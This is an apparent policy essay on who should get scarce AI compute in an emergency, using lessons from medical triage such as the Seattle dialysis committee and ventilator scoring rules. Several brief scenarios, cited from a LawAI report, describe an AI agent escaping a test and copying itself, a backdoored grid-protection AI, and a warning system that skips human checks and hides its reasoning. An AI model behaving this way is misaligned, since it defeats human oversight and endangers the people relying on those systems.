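# Who should get scarce compute in an AI emergency: lessons from medical triage

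## The shortage, the four groups of claimants and the language of triage

Compute is the processing capacity of AI chips. AI companies use it to train models, run experiments and answer users' requests, and they normally buy it. An AI emergency is a crisis that AI causes, or one whose response depends on AI, in which urgent demand for compute exceeds supply. Someone would then have to decide whose work to run first. Four groups could claim compute at once: people defending software and infrastructure against attack, researchers trying to make AI systems less harmful, services such as hospitals and power grids, and ordinary commercial customers. No government or cloud company appears to have adopted a rule for ranking them. Doctors and health officials have had to rank patients for scarce treatment many times, and bioethicists have argued over the results for more than sixty years, so medicine's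 rules and mistakes are a natural place to start.

### Who holds compute

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) gives some of the few public estimates of who uses the world's compute. Epoch, a research group, estimates the total computing power of the chips running in data centres and expresses it as a number of Nvidia H100s, a widely used AI chip. By the end of 2025 manufacturers had sold the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, of which perhaps 12 to 16 million were running, since chips take weeks or months to install. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about 1.7 million, or 10% to 15% of those running. Together, OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the leading AI labs inside Google and Meta probably used less than half. The rest went to smaller AI developers, systems that pick advertisements and posts, and work in fields like biology and robotics. Epoch calls these numbers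 tentative, and the shares depend on how long installation takes.

Ownership of AI compute is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent theirs. They also offer their models through the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, a lab may not have enough control over that cloud capacity to move it to research. So a government that wanted to shift chips between uses in a crisis would have to deal with the companies that own them as well as with the labs.

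A lab uses compute mainly for training models, for research experiments that show what to train, and for inference, which means running the finished models for users. Final training runs take a fairly small share. Epoch AI estimates that they took about $500 million of the roughly $5 billion that OpenAI spent on research and development compute in 2024. Inference is not always the largest use either. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) puts it at under a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026. An experiment can usually stop and resume later, but users notice when a live service stops.

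Chips are also less interchangeable than the totals suggest. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reports that SpaceX, which now owns xAI, ran into mismatched chips and slow connections when it tried to link its Colossus 1 data centre to its other sites. SpaceX rented the building to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month. It is encouraging that Anthropic could use what SpaceX could not, but an official who takes a thousand chips from one claimant may not be giving another a thousand useful ones.

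### Three ways to run short

An emergency could make compute scarce by raising demand, cutting supply or prompting deliberate restrictions. *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a 2025 report from the legal research institute LawAI, describes seven crisis scenarios as plausible within two to five years. It uses them to argue that the US government could not hire enough AI experts in time. The report is not about chips, so the consequences for compute given here are inferences.

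Demand for compute could surge if someone found a method of attack that worked against widely used software, because every organisation running that software would want AI systems to search its code and write repairs in the same week. In one of the LawAI scenarios, an AI espionage agent built by US intelligence breaks out of a test, copies itself across networks and starts looking for more compute in the United States, Europe, Russia and China. Defenders would need extra compute to hunt for the copies, but the copies would be using some of the compute the defenders wanted.

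Supply can also fall when chips, electricity or buildings fail. In another scenario, several grid operators suspect that a hostile state has planted a backdoor in the AI system that guards their networks. Power flows fluctuate while the system's reports show no problem. If the damage spreads, hospitals, water pumps and food refrigeration lose power. Data centres draw on the same grid, so the region could lose compute just when its engineers most want it to examine the suspect model.

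The third kind of shortage results from a government decision. LawAI imagines that a company's model pieces together classified details of American satellite coverage from public material, and the Defense Department obtains legal orders to shut off access to the model. Its users then crowd onto competing models. The chips that ran it still work, and could serve other users if their operator had another model ready to load. A real restriction from 2026 could also cut off some users while freeing chips for others. Parekh (2026), in *AI: SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine*, describes a new US rule that stops Chinese companies from using advanced chips in Southeast Asian data centres, and expects it to free chips for American labs.

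The difference between the three matters for allocation mostly because they last for different lengths of time. A surge should subside as the repairs get done, so a queue may be tolerable. A burnt-out substation or a lost chip factory could mean months of shortage, and a queue is much worse when some claimants may never reach the front. Restrictions last as long as the authority behind them wants, though its options are sometimes limited. In the LawAI scenario, the grid operators cannot switch off the compromised system without disrupting the grid.

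### Ordinary scarcity in 2026

Compute was already tight for much of 2026. According to Epoch AI, the hourly price of renting a chip had risen about 30% over the year by May. Supply was growing fast, but demand grew faster. Li, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, found that the capacity to run AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks, grew much faster than the underlying compute, which rose 2.6-fold. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write, was pulling well ahead of supply.

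Even very large customers could not get all the compute they wanted. According to *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026), Google restricted Meta's use of its Gemini models in June because it could not supply enough capacity, and Meta told its staff to conserve tokens. *Google Limits Meta’s Gemini Access as AI Demand Surges* (Curry, 2026) reports that this delayed some Meta projects. Anthropic covered its own gaps with short-term rentals, which cost more than long-term capacity. Its stock-market filing shows $5.0 billion of such spending for a single quarter, according to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026).

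Buying hardware was no easier. Analysts interviewed in August for *IT infrastructure shortages are real and lasting. Here’s how to cope* (Desmond, 2026) put the rise in memory-chip prices at 50% to 200%. Companies that had usually waited 30 to 45 days for equipment were waiting six, twelve or even eighteen months.

Then, in late November, the rental market weakened. Parekh reports that SpaceX cut its rates for small clusters of Nvidia's Blackwell chips from about $15 an hour per chip to between $10 and $12, and that Anthropic declined to renew its lease on about 50,000 older chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a "sudden overhang of supply". Some kinds of chip had become easier to rent by December 2026, so not all compute is permanently scarce.

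An acute shortage could still occur. In an ordinary shortage, a customer who loses out can pay more, sign a contract for next year or delay a project. In an emergency, harm can come within hours, while new supply takes much longer. Epoch AI notes that CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, needed about three months to install a delivery in the spring of 2025 and still needed weeks by the end of that year. SpaceX and its tenants can end their contracts on 90 days' notice, which is short for a lease but far too long to help against a computer worm. The claims would also arrive together, because the same event would cause them. The highest bid is also a poor guide to the greatest need, since a rural hospital network may have far more at stake in the next six hours than an advertising company but far less money.

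### The four groups

Defensive security is work that finds and repairs weaknesses in software and infrastructure, or detects and stops attacks. Safety research aims to make AI systems less likely to cause harm, and in a crisis much of it would be diagnosing why a model acted as it did and whether others share the fault. A critical service is one whose interruption quickly endangers people, such as a hospital, a power grid or an emergency line. Commercial customers are everyone else who pays for AI.

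Nobody seems to have measured what each group loses by waiting. The table gives reasoned guesses for a serious cyber crisis.

| Claimant | Use of an extra hour of compute | After a day's wait | After a week | After a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive security | Search code for the flaw, test repairs, watch networks for intruders | Attackers enter systems that a repair would have closed | Attacks reach organisations that escaped the first wave | Much of the damage is done, and the work turns to recovery |
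| Safety research | Test whether a model is dangerous, and why | Often little, unless the suspect model is still running | Officials decide whether to withdraw a model without test results | The same fault may enter the next model |
| Critical services | Keep AI-dependent hospital, grid or dispatch systems working | People may die if no manual fallback exists | Staff working by hand tire and make errors | Lasting damage to care or supply, unless staff have rebuilt without AI |
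| Commercial customers | Write code, answer enquiries, process documents | Annoyance and small delays | Missed deadlines and lost sales | Some firms fail and people lose jobs |

If these guesses are roughly right, a critical service with no fallback has the most urgent claim. That claim may be small, since keeping an existing system running may take little compute compared with searching the world's software for a flaw. Safety research is harder to rank because the losses from delaying it come late and are hard to see. A rule based only on the next day's losses will always put it last, even when the missing result would have prevented the next emergency.

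The order is not fixed, though. LawAI describes a military warning system that starts raising alarms based on unreliable data, skips the required check by two human analysts and hides its reasoning when questioned. Finding out why it does this is safety research, and it cannot wait a week.

The categories also overlap. Engineers who look for a backdoor in a grid operator's AI system are doing defensive security and something close to safety research for a critical service. A software firm that handles prescriptions for hospitals is classed as a commercial customer, but it also supports a critical service. Ranking requests by the purpose of the task is therefore better than ranking them by organisation, though purpose is harder to check.

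A fifth party, capability research (research to make AI systems more powerful), already uses a large share of the labs' compute. Most of this research could stop for a month without endangering anyone, which makes it the obvious candidate for reallocation, meaning taking a resource from a current user to give it to another. The labs would object that they had paid for the chips and could lose their lead if they were delayed by a month.

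### Triage and its principles

*Resource Allocation*, which Jonsen and Edwards wrote for medical students, defines rationing as distributing something scarce by rules that assure fairness. Triage is rationing when more patients need attention at once than staff can treat. Jonsen and Edwards describe two kinds. In a crowded emergency department, staff first treat whoever will get worse without immediate care, and stable patients wait. After an earthquake or in battle, staff first treat people they can help quickly and people, such as firefighters, who can go back to helping others. The most badly injured may go untreated if their care would take too much time. Jonsen and Edwards accept this harsher rule only where the general welfare in a crisis clearly requires it.

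A cloud company that followed emergency-department practice would give scarce compute to the hospital whose systems are failing. If it followed disaster triage, it might instead give the compute to the team that can repair the flaw everywhere, leaving the hospital on paper records for another day.

*Principles for allocation of scarce medical interventions* (Persad, Wertheimer and Emanuel, 2009) sorts eight proposed principles for such choices into four families. It calls a principle insufficient if it leaves out something that matters, and flawed if it lets in something that should not matter. An insufficient principle can still be part of a good system, while a flawed one spoils any system that contains it. At the outset, the paper dismisses allocating scarce life-saving treatment by ability to pay, which is how the market normally allocates compute.

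The first family treats people equally. Officials have used lotteries to distribute vaccines, and a cloud company could draw lots among twenty water utilities that all need the same scan. A lottery is quick, needs little information and is hard to corrupt, but it ignores every difference between the entrants, so Persad and colleagues would keep it for choices between roughly equal candidates. Hospitals allocate many intensive-care beds first come, first served. The equivalent for compute is a queue in order of request, or leaving the chips with whoever holds the contract. Persad and colleagues reject this method as flawed because, they argue, it favours people who are rich, well informed and well connected, even though it looks neutral. Their objection seems stronger for compute, where a large technology company can file its requests automatically while a small utility is still working out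 whom to call. The method does spare doctors from taking a ventilator away from a patient who is using it, and a compute queue would likewise avoid reallocation.

Priority to the worst off comes in two versions. The first is sickest first. Transplant programmes give hearts and livers to the sickest patients, and a compute scheme could likewise favour the hospital whose systems are closest to collapse. Persad and colleagues also reject this principle, although emergency rooms use it, because it ignores how much good the treatment will do and assumes that the shortage is temporary, so that the person passed over today can have a turn tomorrow. It also rewards cheating. Some transplant centres misreported their patients' condition to get organs, and organisations would probably exaggerate their need for chips too. The second version is youngest first, which favours those who have had the least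 life. Perhaps the nearest match for compute, though a loose one, is priority for organisations that have never been able to afford good security tools.

The third family seeks the greatest total benefit. Planners have allocated influenza vaccine by the number of lives saved, and the equivalent for compute is to repair a component that runs on a million machines before one that runs on a thousand. But benefit can be measured in more than one way. Persad and colleagues ask whether to save one 20-year-old who could live another 60 years or three 70-year-olds who could live 10 years each. Saving the three would save more lives but only 30 years of life, compared with 60 for the 20-year-old. They leave the case open and conclude that both measures matter and neither is enough. A similar problem for compute is how to weigh many small, certain outages against a small chance of a very large disaster.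 The strength of safety research's claim depends heavily on the answer.

Instrumental value belongs to the fourth family, which concerns social usefulness. It gives priority to those who will help others if they are served first. Vaccine plans have favoured the workers who make the vaccine, and a compute plan could favour the defenders whose repair protects everybody else. These people do not count for more in themselves, and they keep their priority only as long as it helps others. Their usefulness must also be relevant to the shortage. Persad and colleagues observe that funeral directors may be essential in an influenza pandemic but have no special claim when intensive-care beds run short. They also warn of abuse, citing student deferments from military service, and would use the principle only in some public health emergencies. A compute plan could be abused in the same way, since almost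 any AI company could describe its work as essential to defence. The other principle in this family, reciprocity, rewards past sacrifice, as when a former organ donor gets priority for an organ. A firm that gave up chips in an earlier crisis might claim priority for compute on the same grounds.

Allocating compute differs from medical triage in two ways that limit how far the comparison holds. First, patients have equal moral standing, so each is owed an equal chance at a kidney. Companies are not owed an equal chance at compute in the same way, so a fair rule has to consider the people who gain or lose rather than the organisations. Second, compute is easier to share. A heart cannot be divided between patients, but a supply of chips can be split between jobs, at least those that do not need thousands of chips linked in one place, and the chips can be reused when a job ends.

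One way to combine the principles is in strict tiers, which serve each rank in full before the next rank gets anything. Persad and colleagues prefer to balance principles against one another when a specific resource is at stake. The divisibility of compute is an extra reason to agree with them, because the ten-thousandth chip given to the first rank may do less good than the first chip given to the second.

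Apart from the ranking, they require that people be able to see the system as just, so its rules must be public, understandable, open to revision and hard to corrupt. In their view, a fair procedure does not guarantee a just result, but a system that hides its principles to avoid complaints may not be legitimate.

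## Who decides: the Seattle dialysis committee and what replaced it

In Seattle in the 1960s, when dialysis machines were scarce, seven volunteers chose which people with kidney failure would have their blood cleaned by one. The volunteers were conscientious but had almost no rules to follow. Hospitals have since moved towards written criteria, appeals and a decision-maker other than the patient's own doctor. Much of this would apply to compute, although a company that controls chips has a conflict of interest that a hospital mostly lacks.

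### Seven volunteers

Before 1960, connecting a patient to a dialysis machine destroyed an artery and a vein each time, so doctors used it only for people whose kidneys would soon recover. Belding Scribner, a kidney specialist at the University of Washington, then devised a tube that stayed in the patient's arm and allowed repeated treatment. *What Scribner Wrought* (Sanford, 2010) reports that the Seattle Artificial Kidney Center opened in January 1962 with three machines and room for about nine patients. University of Washington Magazine's *A stroke of genius saved countless lives with dialysis* puts the capacity at 12 and the number of patients in need at 60.

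The doctors did not want to choose among their own patients, so they asked the county medical society to appoint a board of physicians to screen out unsuitable candidates and a committee of citizens to choose among the rest. Alexander (1962), who reported on the committee for *Life* magazine, lists its members as a lawyer, a minister, a banker, a housewife, a state official, a labor leader and a surgeon. They served unpaid and anonymously, and they decided not to learn the patients' names.

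Doctors did much of the selection through medical screening. They considered only about one in 50 dying kidney patients suitable, mainly because the rest had other illnesses or could not endure the treatment. They also advised the committee to reject children and anyone over 45. Most of their reasons were medical: older patients tended to develop complications, and the strict diet might stop a child from growing. But their advice also included a judgement about whose death mattered more, because they thought it would be a mistake to accept children if that meant turning away parents.

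The committee then limited the treatment to residents of Washington State, reasoning that their taxes had paid for the research. The doctors told the members that there were no guidelines for the rest of the decision, so the members drew up their own list of factors, including age, sex, marital status, dependants, income, net worth, emotional stability, education, occupation and "future potential".

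Alexander reconstructed one meeting, at which the committee had two places for five candidates, from the members' memories. They doubted that a housewife from Walla Walla could accept treatment, because her family could not afford to move to Seattle. One member favoured a chemist and an accountant for their education. According to Sanford, the banker replied that these two had provided for their families, so their deaths would burden society less. The surgeon took a businessman's church work as a sign that he had the character dialysis required, and the lawyer answered that it would also help him to face death. The labor leader thought a widow with three children would find a new husband more easily than a widow with six. The committee chose the businessman and an aircraft worker with six children.

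The members had a list of factors but no weights, so the same fact could count for a candidate or against him. They knew the method was shaky. The surgeon had nearly voted for drawing straws, and the banker told himself that they were picking experimental subjects rather than making a moral choice. They also lacked information, because all of it came from the patient's own doctor. The state official pointed out that this doctor could hardly ask searching questions when the answers might lose his patient the place.

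By 1965, Sanford reports, the centre also expected patients to guarantee $10,000 a year for three years. Pancake breakfasts and bake sales in the town of Shelton raised the sum for a young milkman. A war veteran withdrew his application because he did not want charity from his neighbours.

### The critics, and the money that ended the choosing

The *Life* article caused a controversy that many scholars treat as the beginning of modern bioethics. In the late 1960s David Sanders and Jesse Dukeminier attacked the committee in a law review article, which Sanford summarises. They accepted that doctors could use wide discretion while testing an experimental treatment, but argued that once the treatment worked, justice required an open and fair way of selecting patients. They said the committee had judged people by a "middle-class suburban value system", under which "a Henry David Thoreau with bad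 kidneys" would have failed. They did not know which selection rule was best, but they thought every rule they considered was better than comparing candidates' social worth case by case. According to Jonsen and Edwards, many bioethicists would have preferred a lottery or first come, first served.

Official advice later reflected this criticism. In 2009 a committee advising the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention drafted guidance on ventilators that cited the Seattle "firestorm" and ruled out ranking people by their overall worth to society. The committee did not rule out priority based on instrumental value, but called it highly controversial and wanted good evidence that it was necessary and would work. The same distinction is useful for compute. Deciding whether a bank deserves chips more than a games company would mean making the kind of judgment the Seattle committee made. Engineers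 can at least try to answer a narrower question, such as how many people will lose power tonight if a particular job does not run.

The need to choose between patients ended before anyone in Seattle found a fair way to do it. In October 1972 President Nixon signed a law that extended Medicare, the federal health insurance programme, to most people with permanent kidney failure. The provision survived partly because Senator Russell Long had just lost a measure on prescription drugs and demanded the kidney coverage in return. Seattle's committee had already stopped work. Sanford dates its end to 1971, when state money, private insurance and donations could cover every suitable patient, while University of Washington Magazine gives 1967 and credits home dialysis.

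The federal programme cost $229 million for about 16,000 patients in 1974 and $23.9 billion for 437,000 in 2007. Increasing supply is also the best answer to a compute shortage, but dialysis patients waited a decade for it.

### Taking the decision away from the bedside

A hospital that runs out of ventilators in a pandemic cannot wait for Congress to act. The University of Pittsburgh's *Allocation of Scarce Critical Care Resources during a Public Health Emergency* (2021), a model policy for hospitals, gives the decision to a triage officer, a physician who is not treating the patient. The officer ranks patients by a written points system, based largely on their chances of survival, and may not use any principle not in the document. A nurse and an administrator help if the hospital can spare them. The team should try to finish its first assessment within 90 minutes.

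The policy's reasons for this separation include making decisions more objective, sparing doctors distress, and avoiding what it calls "conflicts of commitments". A doctor who has promised to do everything for one patient is not in a good position to judge whether the ventilator should go to someone else.

The grounds for appeal are narrow because time is short. A family can challenge the first decision only by claiming that the team miscalculated the score or misused a tiebreaker, and the team then checks for the error. Decisions to take a ventilator from a patient already using it require more clinical judgement, so appeals against them go to a separate committee of at least three people, who can vote by telephone. Neither kind of appeal can succeed by objecting to the rules themselves. A different team periodically reviews the results for unintended disparities between groups.

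Under New York State's 2015 guidelines, the triage officer or committee that decides who gets a ventilator has no direct contact with the patient and works from data that the treating doctor supplies (Han and Koch, 2020, *Clinical and Ethical Considerations in Allocation of Ventilators in an Influenza Pandemic*). At the time of the decision, families can appeal only over procedural or technical errors. Reviewers later check every case to see whether staff followed the guidelines.

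A distant decider may miss what someone close to the case would know. The housewife in Seattle wished she could meet the patients, because she found it hard to judge from a sheet of paper whether a man could hold on. Her wish is understandable, but meeting them would also have given charming patients an advantage. Distance probably does less harm when a decision rests on a few things that staff can measure, such as how well a patient's organs are working. There is no comparable measure for deciding who should get compute. An official who has never seen a water utility's control room may not realise that its manual fallback depends on two engineers who have been awake for thirty hours.

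Separation also doesn't remove the treating doctor's influence, because that doctor still fills in the form. A compute officer would likewise depend on claimants to describe their own need. Spot checks by an engineer who works for none of the claimants would help with both problems.

### Accountability for reasonableness

Reasonable people disagree about how to ration care. From the late 1990s, the philosopher Norman Daniels and the psychiatrist James Sabin argued that a decision can still be legitimate if the body making it meets four conditions, which they called "accountability for reasonableness". They were thinking mainly of health insurers, which can take months to decide whether to cover a treatment, whereas an emergency may allow only hours.

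**Publicity** means that the decision and the reasons for it must be open to everyone. Officials can publish their criteria before a crisis, log their reasons during it and release the log later. Publicity carries an extra risk with compute, because attackers would learn where to look if officials announced that a firm had received 5,000 chips to repair a particular program. Some reasons would have to stay secret until the repair is out, and the rule should set a deadline for releasing them.

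**Relevance** means that decisions must rest on reasons that fair-minded people accept as relevant to meeting varied needs with limited resources. The number of homes without water is such a reason, but church work is not. A panel can agree on most of these reasons in advance. It will not foresee all of them, so the officer on duty should be able to use a new one, provided it is recorded and a reviewer examines it soon afterwards.

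**Revision and appeal** means that people can challenge a decision and that the body will change its policy when better evidence or arguments appear. In an emergency, this may be limited to something like Pittsburgh's check that a score was added up correctly. Compute has an advantage here because an officer could reconsider the whole allocation at least twice a day, as often as hospital leaders under the Pittsburgh policy decide which scores will get a bed. A claimant wrongly refused chips at noon could have them by evening, but that would be too late for a hospital whose systems failed at two.

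**Enforcement** means someone, whether a regulator or the organisation itself, makes sure the first three conditions are met. It is the hardest condition to meet quickly. A regulator can punish a company next month for ignoring the rules, but by then the chips will have gone to the wrong job.

The framework can therefore work in an emergency only if people do most of the work beforehand and check the results afterward. Even hospitals have found that difficult. *Behind the Scenes*, based on interviews with 36 people from 34 US states, includes accounts of states that failed to produce a plan for the COVID-19 pandemic.

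Critics object that a fair procedure doesn't settle who should get scarce resources. Suppose one panel gives the last thousand chips to a failing hospital network and another gives them to the team repairing the flaw everywhere. If both panels publish relevant reasons, hear appeals and answer to a regulator, both decisions meet Daniels and Sabin's conditions, although at most one can be the best use of the chips. The relevance condition also seems to require the moral judgements the procedure was meant to avoid, since somebody must decide who counts as fair-minded.

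Daniels and Sabin could fairly reply that people who cannot agree on the right answer still need a decision they can accept. That is a good reason to adopt the conditions, but the critics are right that the conditions are not enough. They can exclude bad reasons and expose a biased decider, but they don't determine how much compute an officer should give safety research.

### What people in Maryland preferred

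One way to decide what the rules should be is to ask the people who would live under them. Researchers in Maryland did this for ventilators. Daugherty Biddison, Gwon and colleagues (2014), in *The community speaks*, first tried the method with 68 people in an affluent suburb and an inner-city neighbourhood, and found that where people lived strongly shaped how they reasoned. The full study, *Scarce Resource Allocation During Disasters* (Biddison, Gwon and colleagues, 2018), covers 324 people at 15 half-day forums, including the pilots, held across the state between 2012 and 2014.

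The team recruited the public through newspaper and radio advertisements, flyers, Craigslist, colleges, religious institutions and volunteer groups, and paid participants with lunch and a gift card worth $50 to $100. Health and disaster workers met separately so their expertise would not sway everyone else. Participants read about an influenza pandemic and six principles, then discussed them in groups of five to nine with a trained facilitator. They could ask questions of experts, who had been told to give facts but not opinions. Participants filled in a survey before and after.

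The table gives their answers after the discussion.

| Principle | Use often or always | Use never or rarely | Use first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to survive the current illness | 71.1% | 7.6% | 31.2% |
| Likely to live longest afterwards | 56.3% | 16.4% | 37.6% |
| Value to others in the pandemic | 48.1% | 21.3% | 17.2% |
| Has lived through fewer stages of life | 29.5% | 28.4% | 3.2% |
| First come, first served | 21.1% | 47.8% | 9.5% |
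| Lottery | 4.2% | 81.8% | 1.4% |

Participants did not want either of the two survival principles to decide everything. They showed little support for the lottery, which many bioethicists would have preferred to the Seattle committee's method. Nearly half wanted to use value to others often or always, but they disagreed about what it meant. Some meant people who could help in the pandemic, and others meant people who could help rebuild society after it. A compute plan would raise the same disagreement about whether "useful" work means stopping today's attack or preventing the next one.

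People were more divided over reallocation. Asked whether staff should ever take a ventilator from one patient and give it to another when both would die without it, 63% said yes, including 79% of the professionals and 58% of the public. About half of those who answered both before and after the discussion changed their minds. Biddison and colleagues point out that without some reallocation, any scheme becomes first come, first served once the ventilators run out. The same would happen with compute if every existing contract stayed untouched.

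Such forums are good at revealing objections that experts have missed. Many lay participants expected emergency rules to be unfair in familiar ways, and one said that first come, first served was not worth discussing because people without insurance would not get a ventilator anyway. Black participants were less likely than white ones to favour saving the most years of life and more likely to favour first come, first served, a difference that overall averages would hide.

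The forums cannot show what the whole state thinks, because the sample was not random, 63% of the lay participants had a college degree, and people who could not spare half a day stayed away. A popular principle can also be unjust. Some participants wanted prisoners to go to the back of the queue, which again ranks patients by social worth, so lay involvement does not prevent prejudice. Some participants also resisted the question itself. Lay participants in Maryland first asked whether someone could build more ventilators, and *Ethical dilemmas due to the Covid-19 pandemic* describes Canadian participants who would not accept the premise of extreme scarcity.

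The Maryland team later published a statewide framework, *Too Many Patients* (Biddison, Faden and colleagues, 2018), built on a basic scoring system with adjustments. A similar exercise for compute would have to take place well before an emergency, and its organisers would have to explain much more than they would for ventilators.

### Who could decide for compute

An AI lab that controls its own chips, whether it owns or rents them, can decide fastest. Its staff know what each job does and which jobs can pause, and they can act within minutes. But the lab also wants that compute for its capability research, its safety research and its paying customers. Its conflict of interest is worse than a treating doctor's, because the doctor is biased towards a patient, while the lab would be ruling on its own claim and could profit from the decision.

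The conflict of interest is greatest over safety research. If the model under suspicion is the lab's own, the test that needs compute could force the lab to withdraw a product. This can distort the ranking even if everyone is honest, because people who have spent two years building a model will tend to believe that it is probably fine and that the test can wait.

A lab could copy hospitals by appointing an allocation officer who reports to neither the product team nor the research team, applies written criteria and keeps a log. That may be enough when two water utilities want the same scan, since the lab gains little either way, but it is not enough when the competing use is the lab's own training run. A hospital also employs its triage officer, but it does not normally fall behind a competitor because of which patient gets the ventilator. Outsiders should therefore decide in advance when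 a lab must suspend its own research and how much of it. The lab's officer could then allocate the compute this frees.

A cloud provider can see the load across many customers and move chips between them, but it often won't know what customers use the chips for, because they keep their work confidential. It also may not be neutral. Google runs its own AI lab, so when it limited Meta's use of Gemini, it was rationing a competitor. There is no particular reason to doubt that Google was short of capacity, but an outsider would have had trouble checking.

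In Seattle, the lawyer asked what the committee should do if a rich man offered to finance the whole programme in return for a place for his candidate. He thought that accepting might do the most good for everyone, but his colleagues disagreed. Cloud providers would face a similar question if a large customer offered to pay for a new data centre in return for having its jobs run first today. The provider should refuse, because the new data centre cannot help anyone in this emergency and the customer's jobs may delay more urgent ones.

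A government agency can weigh a hospital's request against a bank's without owning either, and it answers to courts and elected officials, though it may not have the legal power to direct companies. Its main weakness is that the government would be requesting compute too, and its army and intelligence services will say that their needs are vital and their reasons secret. An agency could at least separate the office that ranks requests from the office that runs the government's own cyber defence. LawAI's doubts about whether the US government could find enough AI experts in time also apply here.

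An independent panel would have the fewest conflicts of interest, but it would still need criteria. The Seattle committee was independent too, and its members still argued about widows' marriage prospects. A panel would also be too slow to rank requests during an emergency, so it would be more useful writing the rules beforehand, hearing serious appeals and reading the logs afterwards. Its members should be named publicly so the public can check what shares they hold. Avoiding conflicts will rule out many of the people who understand AI workloads best, since they tend to work for the companies concerned. They could still advise the panel without a vote, as two kidney doctors did in Seattle.

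## Ventilator plans: ranking patients by predicted survival

The Seattle committee argued over church work and widows because nobody had given it a rule. Ventilator plans contain some of the most detailed triage rules anyone has written. A ventilator breathes for a patient whose lungs are failing, and when there are too few, most American plans rank patients by a score that predicts who will survive. Since 2020, researchers have tested several of these rules on the records of real patients. In those tests, using a score would have saved more lives than a lottery, though the gain was fairly small. Officials and hospitals also had to rewrite parts of their plans after complaints from disabled people and evidence of racial bias.

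### New York's rule, step by step

The New York State Task Force on Life and the Law's *Ventilator Allocation Guidelines* (2015) grew out of a 2007 draft that other states copied. The plan aims to save the most lives, and it counts a life as saved if the patient survives the present illness, however long they live afterwards. The Task Force refused to give health workers priority. It also rejected old age as a criterion, because using it would discriminate against the elderly and because age already affects the health measures indirectly. Before ranking patients, hospitals must conserve ventilators by postponing operations that need them. The equivalent for compute would be to pause experiments that can wait.

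The patient's own doctor first checks for conditions that would kill the patient almost immediately even with treatment, such as a cardiac arrest that nobody witnessed, or burns with a predicted survival of 10% or less. If the medical records are missing, staff may assume the patient has none of these conditions.

The doctor then calculates a SOFA (Sequential Organ Failure Assessment) score, which assigns 0 to 4 points to each of six systems: lungs, blood clotting, liver, circulation, brain and kidneys. The points for four of the six come mainly from laboratory measurements, such as the oxygen in the patient's blood. The brain's points depend on how well the patient opens their eyes, speaks and moves. The total runs from 0 to 24, and a higher score means a greater risk of death. A triage officer or committee converts the score to a colour, and repeats this after 48 hours, after 120 hours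 and every 48 hours after that.

| Colour | On arrival | After 48 hours | After 120 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red: first claim on a ventilator | 7 or less, or only one failing organ | 7 or less and falling; for patients who began as yellow, 11 or less and falling | 7 or less and still falling |
| Yellow: a ventilator if any are left | 8 to 11 | 7 or less, unchanged | 7 or less, with a fall of under 3 points in 72 hours |
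| Blue: no ventilator while they are scarce | Above 11, or an excluded condition | Above 11, or 8 to 11 and unchanged, or an excluded condition | Above 11, or 7 or less and unchanged, or an excluded condition |
| Green: no ventilator needed | No significant organ failure | Coming off the ventilator | Coming off the ventilator |

Staff may not compare patients within a colour. The Task Force did not think a score of 5 meant a better chance of survival than a score of 6, so if ten red patients need a ventilator and only three are available, the officer draws lots. The one exception is that when adults and children have equal chances, patients aged 17 or under go first, because the Task Force found a strong public preference for saving children.

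Suppose a patient arrives with a score of 9 and gets a ventilator because one is free. If the score is still 9 two days later, the patient moves to the blue category and can lose the ventilator. If it has dropped to 8, the patient moves to red and can't lose it to another patient. The officer removes a ventilator only when a patient in a higher category is waiting, so a blue patient can lose one to a red or yellow patient, but a yellow patient only to a red one. The officer takes ventilators from blue patients first, again drawing lots to choose among patients of the same colour. The officer normally has to wait for one of the fixed assessments before removing a ventilator, but a patient who develops an excluded condition can lose it at any time.

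The 120-hour chart oddly gives no colour to a patient who scores between 8 and 11. It also gives a patient with a low but unchanged score the same blue as someone who scores 15, which could have been disastrous with COVID-19. *Simulating crisis triage* (Walsh, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used the records of 2,365 patients whom one New York health system put on ventilators in the spring of 2020. They spent 24,138 days on ventilators, or about ten days each. Someone whose lungs alone had failed could score 4 for a week and then recover, but under New York's rule that patient could have lost the ventilator on the fifth day.

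The Task Force wrote its protocols for influenza and said that nobody had tested them in a real emergency. It wanted hospitals to collect data from the first day of a pandemic and revise the thresholds as they learned how the disease behaved.

### Pittsburgh and Italy

The 21 March 2020 draft of the Pittsburgh framework, the University of Pittsburgh's *Model hospital policy for allocation of ventilators* (2020), defined benefit more broadly. It called survival to hospital discharge a "thin conception" of doing the greatest good and aimed to save years of life as well. According to *How Should We Ethically Allocate Scarce Critical Care Resources During COVID-19 Pandemic?*, from the university's affiliated hospital group, UPMC, hundreds of American hospitals had adopted the framework or were about to.

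By April 2020 the framework gave each patient a priority score from 1 to 8, and patients with lower scores went first. Part of the score came from a measure such as SOFA, and the rest from whether the patient had a severely limited life expectancy even if they survived the present illness. Hospitals could convert the scores into three colour groups. Unlike New York, the University of Pittsburgh (2020) kept every patient who would normally qualify for intensive care eligible, and the number of available beds determined how far down the list staff could go. The difference may be small in a severe shortage, since the last patient on the list gets nothing either way, but with an exclusion list, some people are told in advance that they don't count. The June 2021 revision made equity a goal alongside saving lives.

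Italian doctors had no time to set up a points system. Cases in Italy rose from 2,502 to 10,149 within a week, according to a 2020 opinion piece by Shea, Laudanski and Solomon. On 6 March 2020, the country's society of intensive-care doctors (SIAARTI) published guidance that compared the situation to wartime triage. The society told doctors that they might have to set an age limit for intensive care, to keep places for people with the best chance of survival and the most years of life ahead. It also asked them to review every admission daily. Its revised guidance of January 2021 no longer treated age alone as a sufficient reason to refuse someone intensive care.

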